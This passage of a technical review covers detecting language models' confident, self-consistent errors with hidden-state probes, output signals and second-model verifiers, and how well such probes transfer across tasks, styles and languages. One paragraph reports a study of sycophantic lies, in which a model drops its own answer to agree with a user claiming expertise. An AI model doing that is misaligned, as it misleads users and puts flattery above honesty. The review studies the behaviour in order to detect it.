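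The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives 1859 a probability of 0.8 as the year the Suez Canal opened, and 1869 a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, fifteen samples would all be 1859 only 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). But researchers often sample at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the ratio of the two probabilities and raises the probability of 1859 to 0.94. All fifteen samples would then be 1859 40% of the time.

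### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, from a firm that compares commercial models. Artificial Analysis puts 3,000 questions to each model once and reports a "hallucination rate":

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Right answers don't appear in the formula, so a model that got 99% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%, even though only 1% of its answers were wrong.

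In November 2026, the rate at maximum effort was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The September figures aren't comparable with the November ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions in October that had become too easy or were public.

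The firm also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and a net score of 46, got 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Ignoring partly right answers, Claude's coverage was about 90% and its selective risk was 24%, while Gemini's were 63% and 7%.

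These figures show how readily a model answers, but not how confident it was, because they count a wrong answer the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.3. Measuring confident errors requires repeated samples or token probabilities, and most of that evidence comes from smaller, open-weight models. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three such models roughly 6,100 questions about company filings, then sampled eight more answers to each question a model got wrong. All eight matched the original wrong answer for 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors, 44% of Gemma-2-9B's and 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Models of similar size can therefore differ greatly in how many of their errors are confident.

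### Why a model repeats the same error

One likely cause of confident errors is a false statement in the training data, such as the wrong opening year for the Suez Canal. The model will then probably repeat the error every time it is asked.

Models can also fail on questions they are able to answer, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reported that they sometimes do so with high certainty. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model knew the right answer and whether it was certain of the wrong one. They collected six answers to each question from Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and counted a question as known if all six were right. They then asked the known questions again with different instructions, and the models got 4% to 14% of them wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first gave the polar bear as Greenland's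 national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had the knowledge by shifting their hidden states toward those typical of right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known trivia questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports their classification, although most of the errors remained in both groups.

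Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. The threshold for certainty was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which need not be close to 1. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5 before instruction tuning, and about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 after it. Certain errors were also more likely than others to recur when the instructions changed.

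A third cause is missing information. Contracts and manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it in only one place. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer when asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list.

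Wu and Xiao studied confident errors in a controlled setting by inventing vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and having models write multiple-choice questions about them. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words with their usual meaning. It made 229 errors on 761 questions, and 93 of those errors (41%) recurred in all ten further samples.

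On questions that redefined common words, disagreement among samples predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.56 and stated confidence with 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the model the source's definitions raised its accuracy on all the synthetic questions from 70% to 97%. Definitions the model wrote from its own knowledge hardly helped, fixing 86 errors but creating 79 new ones.

### How detectors cope with self-consistent errors

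In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of detector on trivia and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They had each model answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, and used Llama-3.1-70B to label the answers. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if the original answer and all 15 samples had the same meaning, according to the test that semantic entropy uses.

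In Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a greater share of the larger models' errors, at least in these two families.

Tan and colleagues then built two test sets for each model and dataset. One contained correct answers and self-consistent errors, and the other contained correct answers and the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, followed by the range across four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-12B) and both datasets.

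| Detector | Llama, SciQ: self-consistent | Llama, SciQ: inconsistent | Range: self-consistent | Range: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

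Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from its definition. When all samples agree, the entropy is zero, so no right answer can look more certain than a self-consistent error. A right answer can at best tie, which counts as half in the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.46 would result if 92% of the right answers were also unanimous. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because semantic entropy used ten samples and the error labels used fifteen.

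The probes had the same design as SAPLMA and read the last token. They did best on self-consistent errors, but the test favoured them because Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error. Inconsistent errors may dominate an ordinary training set, and a probe trained on it could learn mostly to recognize those. Simhi and colleagues increased the share of confident errors on known questions in a probe's training data to 65%, and that probe caught more of these errors than a standard probe did.

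### Checking with a second model

Tan and colleagues suspected that a model's own hidden states contain too little information about its self-consistent errors. Their *cross-model probe* adds a second language model, the verifier, which reads the question and the base model's answer. One probe reads the base model's hidden state h_M, another reads the verifier's hidden state h_V, and the final error score is a weighted average:

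score = (1 − λ) · Probe_M(h_M) + λ · Probe_V(h_V)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and was chosen on validation data. The verifier doesn't generate anything, so it needs only one pass over the text.

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between models in the questions they got wrong despite having learned the answers. If one model has learned the year 1859 and the other 1869, the second model's hidden states may show that "1859" conflicts with what it has learned.

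With probes trained on the same dataset, adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, it rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The next table shows how the choice of verifier affects detection of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where a probe on Qwen's own hidden states scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Best λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
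|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

When the verifier is large, nearly all the weight goes to its probe, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best combination ignored the base model's hidden states altogether. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the larger model's greater knowledge, not from combining information from both models. Someone who can run a 70-billion-parameter verifier could also have it answer the question, but Tan and colleagues didn't test that alternative. When the verifier was a different 3-billion-parameter model, its probe was almost as good as a probe on the model that wrote the answer, so most of the signal was not specific to the answering model.

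### Unanimous answers about company filings

Wang compared probes with output signals only among answers that the model repeated in all eight samples. The questions came from the FinQA and TAT-QA datasets. For each question, the model read an excerpt from a company filing, found the relevant figures and calculated something from them, such as a percentage change. A program marked the answer right if it was within 2% of the reference, after allowing for differences in units.

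The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The output signals were three token-probability scores and P(True), used individually or combined by a trained classifier. The table gives AUROCs among unanimous answers, and its last column is the probe's AUROC minus that of the best single output signal.

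| Dataset and model | Wrong answers | Best single signal | Outputs combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer | Lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.151 (0.125 to 0.178) |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.151 (0.098 to 0.201) |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.131 (0.101 to 0.160) |
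| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 74 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 | 0.058 (−0.034 to 0.118) |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.121 (−0.011 to 0.205) |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 | 0.091 (0.002 to 0.164) |

On FinQA, the probe clearly beat both the best single signal and the combination. On TAT-QA, it was ahead for all three models, but there were too few confident errors to be sure that the lead is real. The probes also didn't transfer between the datasets. Training on one and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe was usually worse than the output signals.

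Part of the probes' lead on FinQA probably comes from the wording of the text. As a control, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which contain no information about finance. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 questions. That set wasn't restricted to unanimous answers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a simple text classifier might do as well as the best output signal on FinQA. The FinQA probes exceed 0.625 by about 0.08 to 0.14.

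The probe given only the question and the filing, before the model had written anything, did nearly as well on FinQA. For Llama, including the answer raised the score by only 0.003. Much of the probe's signal therefore comes from how risky the question is.

Wang also sorted the unanimous FinQA errors by type. The ranges cover the three models.

| Error | Share | Probe | Outputs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
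| Right figures, wrong calculation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Missing or wrong figure | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Wrong sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Wrong power of ten | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Declined to answer | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The probe's advantage was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs, where the output signals were close to useless. Both methods detected refusals easily. Removing refusals changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01, so the probe wasn't simply detecting them.

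### Errors that still get through

In both studies, the probes did worse on confident errors, but most output signals dropped more. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on the same dataset scored 0.06 to 0.14 lower on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. Token probability dropped by 0.15 to 0.23 and semantic entropy by 0.33 to 0.47. P(True) dropped by only 0.09 to 0.15, but from a lower starting point. In Wang's FinQA test, the probes scored 0.02 to 0.06 lower on unanimous answers than on all answers, while the combined output signals scored 0.06 to 0.21 lower.

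Hidden states may therefore be more useful for confident answers than an average over all answers suggests. Across all FinQA answers, adding the probe to Wang's four output signals gave a conditional gain of 0.09 for Qwen, 0.04 for Llama and 0.07 for Gemma. On TAT-QA, the gains were 0.01 to 0.02. The FinQA gains are mostly larger than those Li and colleagues measured, but they would probably shrink if Wang's baseline also included the text and agreement among samples.

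Even with a better ranking, reviewers would still miss many errors. The table gives the percentage of errors on FinQA that they would catch by checking the 20% of answers with the worst scores. Checking a random 20% of answers would catch 20% of the errors.

| Model and errors | P(True) | Outputs combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
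| Qwen3-8B, unanimous | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unanimous | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B, unanimous | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

Qwen got 30% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking would catch only 66% of its errors with this budget. The probe caught 45%, leaving an error rate of about 21% among the unchecked answers, compared with 24% for P(True). About 60% of Qwen's unanimous errors, or about 11% of all its answers, went unchecked. For Llama, routing by output signals caught fewer unanimous errors than random checks would, because it sent reviewers to the answers that looked doubtful. Wang also tried using part of the budget to check doubtful-looking answers and the rest to check those the probe ranked worst, but this didn't reliably catch more errors than the probe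 alone.

Some of these "errors" may be right answers marked wrong, a problem that Kamath and colleagues found among BERT's confident errors. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the FinQA labels are wrong, with about as many right answers marked wrong as wrong answers marked right. Right answers marked wrong could account for two or three percentage points of the 19% of Qwen's answers that were unanimous and wrong. For Llama, the figure is only 5%, so they could account for a large part of it if Llama's labels are equally noisy.

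A second model won't help much when both models lack the same information. In Wu and Xiao's synthetic test, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with an expected 29% if their errors were independent. This shows that a different model isn't always an independent check, though the 78% isn't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, which counts only repeated, matching errors.

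Wu and Xiao didn't test probes. A probe might learn that capitalized words in contracts are risky, but no hidden state can contain a definition that was in neither the prompt nor the training data. Supplying the definition addresses the problem more directly, though it fixed only about half of GPT-5.6-terra's errors on real contracts. It can also make the remaining errors easier to detect. When Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, received short definitions based on the contracts, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.64 to 0.87.

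## What do correctness probes detect, and do they transfer?

A probe trained on correctness labels learns whatever best separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. This may be an internal sign that the answer is true, the model's own judgement of its answer, the question's difficulty or topic, or the format of the text. In most datasets, all of these correlate with correctness, so a high AUROC on held-out questions from the same dataset doesn't show which of them the probe uses. This matters when the questions change. For example, a probe that has only learned that the model is bad at history won't help find the errors among history answers.

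Distinguishing between two explanations of a probe's scores requires answers for which they predict opposite scores. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as Kirin's logic test did, rules out difficulty. Scoring each task separately rules out task type. Ruling out the model's own judgement of its answers requires right answers that it rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

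### Task type as a shortcut

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a simple shortcut in RAGTruth, the set of responses based on supplied documents. The shortcut is the type of task, of which RAGTruth has three: answering questions, summarising, and writing descriptions from structured data. In the test set for Llama-2-7B, about 82% of the descriptions contained unsupported statements, compared with about 34% of the other responses. A rule that flags every description and nothing else therefore catches 54% of the responses with unsupported statements and wrongly flags 12% of those without, for an AUROC of 0.71.

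SAPLMA scored 0.70 on the same responses. ReDeEP, a more elaborate method based on attention and hidden states, scored 0.73 to 0.75 on the three tasks together, but one version dropped to 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions when each task was scored separately. The structured data was in JSON format, and a linear probe on the last layer identified JSON prompts perfectly. The hidden states still contained some real signal, since a logistic regression scored 0.64 to 0.69 within the tasks, though this was well below its 0.80 on all three together.

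### Separating correctness from self-judgement

Self-judgement is harder to rule out because a model's judgement of its own answer is usually somewhat correlated with whether the answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for cases where a model misjudged its own answer. The base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a given character in a film.

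Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random. The model then saw each answer again with the question "Do you believe the answer above is correct?", and Lu recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". A pair stayed in the study only if both probabilities were at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This gives four cells:

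| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The hidden state came from the last token of the answer, before the judgement question appeared. Let μ_A be the average hidden state in cell A, and so on. Lu computed two directions:

W_judge = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

W_judge compares endorsed with rejected answers separately among right and wrong answers, so correctness cancels out. W_correct compares right with wrong answers at a fixed judgement. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the difference between answers that are right and endorsed (A) and answers that are wrong and rejected (D). Both directions should score A above D, so comparing those cells can't distinguish them. Comparing the other two cells can, because a correctness score should put B (right but rejected) above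 C (wrong but endorsed), and a self-judgement score should do the reverse.

A small example shows how an ordinary probe can go wrong. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for those it rejects. If the model endorses 80% of its right answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones, the average state is (1, 1.2) for right answers and (−1, −1.2) for wrong ones. A probe that uses the difference between these averages has the direction (2, 2.4). It scores right answers 6.8 if endorsed (A) and −2.8 if rejected (B), and wrong answers 2.8 if endorsed (C) and −6.8 if rejected (D). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe has a high AUROC of 0.96, but it ranks every wrong answer in C above every right answer in B.

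Lu's models behaved similarly. Lu computed a simple difference between right and wrong answers without using the judgement labels. When fitted on one subject and tested on the other, it ranked C above B 57% to 87% of the time. The table gives the corresponding transfer results for the two separate directions, as AUROCs on cells B and C only. The self-judgement direction should predict the judgement, and the correctness direction should predict correctness.

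| Base model | Self-judgement: maths to films | Self-judgement: films to maths | Correctness: maths to films | Correctness: films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight tests. The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, and in seven of them the 95% interval excluded chance. The pattern held when Lu applied the directions to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, with scores of 0.54 to 0.82 for self-judgement and 0.21 to 0.49 for correctness. It also held after controlling for response length and probability, and in a version that used only differences between two answers to the same question.

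I would put less weight on "transfer" than the headline result suggests, because the correctness direction mostly failed even within the same subject. On held-out questions from that subject, it beat chance only for Llama on maths, and its other seven scores were between 0.22 and 0.48. This is probably because W_correct and W_judge overlap. Averaging over the cells cancels self-judgement from W_correct, but it doesn't make W_correct perpendicular to W_judge. If self-judgement has a larger effect on the hidden state than correctness does, a score along W_correct will still follow self-judgement when the two conflict.

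The sample is also very different from ordinary output. Depending on the model and subject, between 3% and 43% of the questions met the selection criteria. Half of the remaining answers are wrong by design, and 25% to 45% are in B or C. Requiring a right and a wrong answer to the same question also excludes self-consistent errors. The directions are simple differences of averages, so a trained or nonlinear probe might isolate correctness better. The experiment does show that a probe can transfer well because it tracks self-judgement, so successful transfer alone is not evidence that a probe detects truth.

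### What the self-judgement signal is worth

If a probe mostly tracks self-judgement, its value depends on how accurate that judgement is. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* gives figures for ordinary trivia answers, without Lu's selection. Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 questions and got 75.5% right. When shown its answers again and asked whether they were correct, it endorsed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. About 17% of all its answers were wrong but endorsed, and only 1.5% were right but rejected. Withholding the rejected answers would cut the error rate from 24.5% to 18%.

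The hidden state at the line break just after the answer predicted this verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, before the model received the request for a verdict. A combination of token probability, stated confidence and the correctness label scored 0.908. Among wrong answers, the hidden state scored 0.958 and the combination 0.715. These scores measure how well the model's verdicts on its answers can be predicted, and they would be just as high if the verdicts were poor.

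The study also tested whether the same hidden state contains anything beyond the model's verdict. Given a second attempt, Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, about a third of them to right ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.614 for predicting which changes would succeed, compared with 0.475 for the combined output signals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 0.774 and 0.568. The probe still helped after the study controlled for how likely the model was to know the answer. So the hidden state seems to contain some information about the right answer that the verdict leaves out, although Gemma's 0.614 is a weak signal.

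Gemma also uses the state at the line break. Replacing the answer's token embeddings with averages almost eliminated its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and putting back the original line-break state restored about 74% of that ability. Removing the line-break state alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer holds the same information.

### Transfer between tasks

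Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a separate linear probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA test factual recall, SQuAD supplies a passage with each question, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K consist of maths problems. The base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B) wrote their own answers.

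Probes transferred among the three factual-recall datasets, but in most other combinations AUROC dropped substantially. To find out why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weight vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖ · ‖w_B‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs of probes were below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions were above 0.7. "Orthogonal" is a slight exaggeration, as a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Still, when the probes were forced to use few of the hidden state's 3,584 numbers, most pairs had less than 15% of those numbers in common. Cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost.

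They then looked for a way to use a probe on an unfamiliar task while accepting at most 30% of the wrong answers. With an ordinary threshold, the probes accepted on average 34% of the wrong answers and 52% of the right ones, and in the worse cases they accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers. A more cautious method, which sets the threshold using several known tasks, accepted 9% of the wrong answers and 24% of the right ones. A stricter threshold can limit the harm when a probe ranks answers badly, but it also rejects most of the right answers.

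Dubanowska and colleagues' results look even worse. Five detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B scored between 0.48 and 0.55. I think this is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. For most of the detectors, they kept the layer and settings that had worked best on all of RAGTruth together, where a detector can score well just by recognising JSON. In their tests between RAGTruth tasks, logistic regression had learned little that could transfer, since it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on.

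Other results fit the idea that distance matters. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of their three datasets (trivia, maths and medicine) and tested them on the third. Neither ordinary probes nor their version with inserted vectors transferred reliably, and the only clearly meaningful result was on trivia. Wang's probes failed to transfer even between two sets of questions about company filings. But in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a small neural network transferred in both directions between GSM8K and the much harder competition problems of OlympiadBench, and beat all the baselines each time. The network trained on GSM8K did about as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench.

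### Training on several datasets

A probe trained on one dataset can rely on that dataset's quirks. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that training on several datasets can make probes transfer much better. Across eight models, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. They then trained on several datasets at once and tested on one they had left out. The average rose from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B, and from 0.62 to 0.73 for Llama-3.2-1B, but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 for three GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are smaller and had no instruction tuning, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

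Azizian and colleagues also tried training on six datasets, but this left a substantial gap on the seventh, as did a network of 16 specialised probes. A weighted sum of the probes from the other six tasks did worse than a probe trained on the seventh, even though the weights were fitted to labels from that task.

One difference is that Cho and colleagues' models read answers supplied by the datasets, while Azizian and colleagues' models wrote their own. Supplied wrong answers may share features, such as being common misconceptions, that a model's own errors lack. Cho and colleagues also left HaluEval out of their average. Their TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Reversing the score of the probe at 0.18 would raise its AUROC to 0.82, so it had found something relevant but with the wrong sign. That may well be wording,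 since Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-similarity control solved HaluEval easily.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that hidden states contain directions ranging from ones that work for all kinds of truth to ones that work for a single kind. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

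That joint probe's training data included sycophantic lies, so the result shows that a common direction exists, but not that a probe would find it without examples from the new domain. The papers conflict less on this point than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues' probe trained on all seven datasets also performed nearly as well as the specialised ones, while the probes that were not trained on the target task failed.

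Ying and colleagues also found a much better predictor of transfer than the ordinary cosine:

w_A·Σ·w_B / √((w_A·Σ·w_A) · (w_B·Σ·w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. The formula gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but if the second coordinate of the hidden states has a hundredth of the first's variance, and the two are uncorrelated, the new measure is 0.83. The new measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the cosine. The close fit isn't very surprising, because the formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It also requires a probe trained on the target domain, and anyone with the labels to train one could measure the AUROC directly. Its main use is to show that a low cosine between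 two probes is poor evidence that they detect different things.

Training a probe on a mixture of datasets seems to help most on tasks similar to those in the mixture. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes trained on both trivia and GSM8K often had the best or second-best Brier score on new sets of maths problems and factual questions. The benefit was less consistent on the MMLU and GPQA exam questions.

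### Style, specialty and source in medical questions

Two datasets usually differ at once in style, topic and how their wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed these one at a time in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 MedQA exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language.

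The base models were Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained a question, an answer and then a request to say whether the answer was medically correct. The probe used the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook-style questions. The table shows how much their AUROC fell under each change.

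| Change | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam | 0.21 |

The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60 on MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 of the questions in MedQA's style, with the same answers, left the AUROC at 0.56, so question format doesn't explain the drop. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong options were written, though they didn't test this.

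The difference between the effects of style and source is less certain than it appears in the table, because the best layer was chosen for each style using the test answers but kept fixed across datasets. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the loss from style was between 0.08 and 0.16, which could exceed the loss on MMLU. Training on all four styles reduced the loss from style by about 0.06. On 84 questions written by real patients, the probes scored 0.70 for Qwen and 0.68 for Llama, but only 0.61 and 0.54 for the two Gemma models.

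Self-judgement may explain part of these results too. The prompt asked the model for a verdict, and the probe used the model's state just before it gave one. P(True), taken from the same prompt, did as well as the probe for Llama and came within 0.01 of it for Qwen. For these two models, its performance also dropped less than the probe's when the style changed.

### Transfer between languages

The best evidence that a probe can work on unfamiliar text comes from tests that ask the same questions in different languages. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on answers in French and tested it on answers in five other languages. The probe's input was a weighted average of all layers at the last token of the answer. The questions were everyday questions from MKQA and exam questions from Global-MMLU, the latter given without their answer options.

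The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B. The French-trained probe scored 0.82 and 0.78 on French. An "own-language probe" is trained on the test language, and "likelihood" is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Test language | MKQA: French probe | MKQA: own-language probe | MKQA: likelihood | Exam: French probe | Exam: own-language probe | Exam: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
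| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On MKQA, the French probe lost almost no performance in Spanish or Russian, so at least some of what it learned doesn't depend on the words of one language. The loss doesn't follow linguistic distance exactly. In English, the probe scored 0.70, 0.08 less than an English-trained probe, even though English is closer to French than Russian is. The probe clearly failed only in Japanese, where the labels were also the least reliable because the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed less with native speakers.

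The French probe beat likelihood in both Spanish tests and narrowly in one Russian test, but did worse in the other three. Someone without labels in the new language could therefore do about as well with token probabilities. The probe's scores were much better calibrated than raw likelihood in most tests, but their calibration was not reliable. On the exam questions, the probe's ECE rose from 0.16 in French to 0.42 in Russian.

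### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what "transfer" covers. Moving from one set of trivia questions to another, or from French to Spanish, changes little about how the model produces its answer, while moving from trivia to word problems changes a lot because the answer then depends on several steps of calculation. Most of the successes involve small changes, and many of the failures involve large ones. Similarity between datasets does not guarantee transfer, however, since the probes failed on MedMCQA even though it looks close to MedQA.

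The tests also define errors differently. In TruthfulQA, an error is a false answer. In RAGTruth, it is a statement that the documents don't support, even if it is true. In Ying and colleagues' sycophancy test, it is an answer the model gives by abandoning its own view. A probe that detected falsehood perfectly would still do badly on the last two, but it would be misleading to call that a failure to generalise.

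Answer format has a similar effect. Many probes that transfer well were trained and tested on prewritten statements or candidate answers, often in matched pairs, rather than on the model's own answers.

Finally, researchers compare transferred probes with different baselines, so they can describe the same result differently. An AUROC of 0.72, for example, is far above chance, clearly worse than the 0.80 of a probe trained on the new data, and no improvement if token probabilities score 0.75. All three descriptions fit the French probe when it is tested on Russian exam questions.

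### Testing a probe on new data

None of these studies shows how to predict whether a probe will transfer, so the user has to label some answers from the new source. Two hundred are enough for a first check. If half of them are wrong and the AUROC is about 0.75, the 95% margin is roughly ±0.07. A sample that size would reveal a drop as large as the one on MedMCQA, but it could miss a loss of 0.05. The probe's layer, weights and threshold should stay fixed, because choosing them again on the new answers would hide a failure to transfer.

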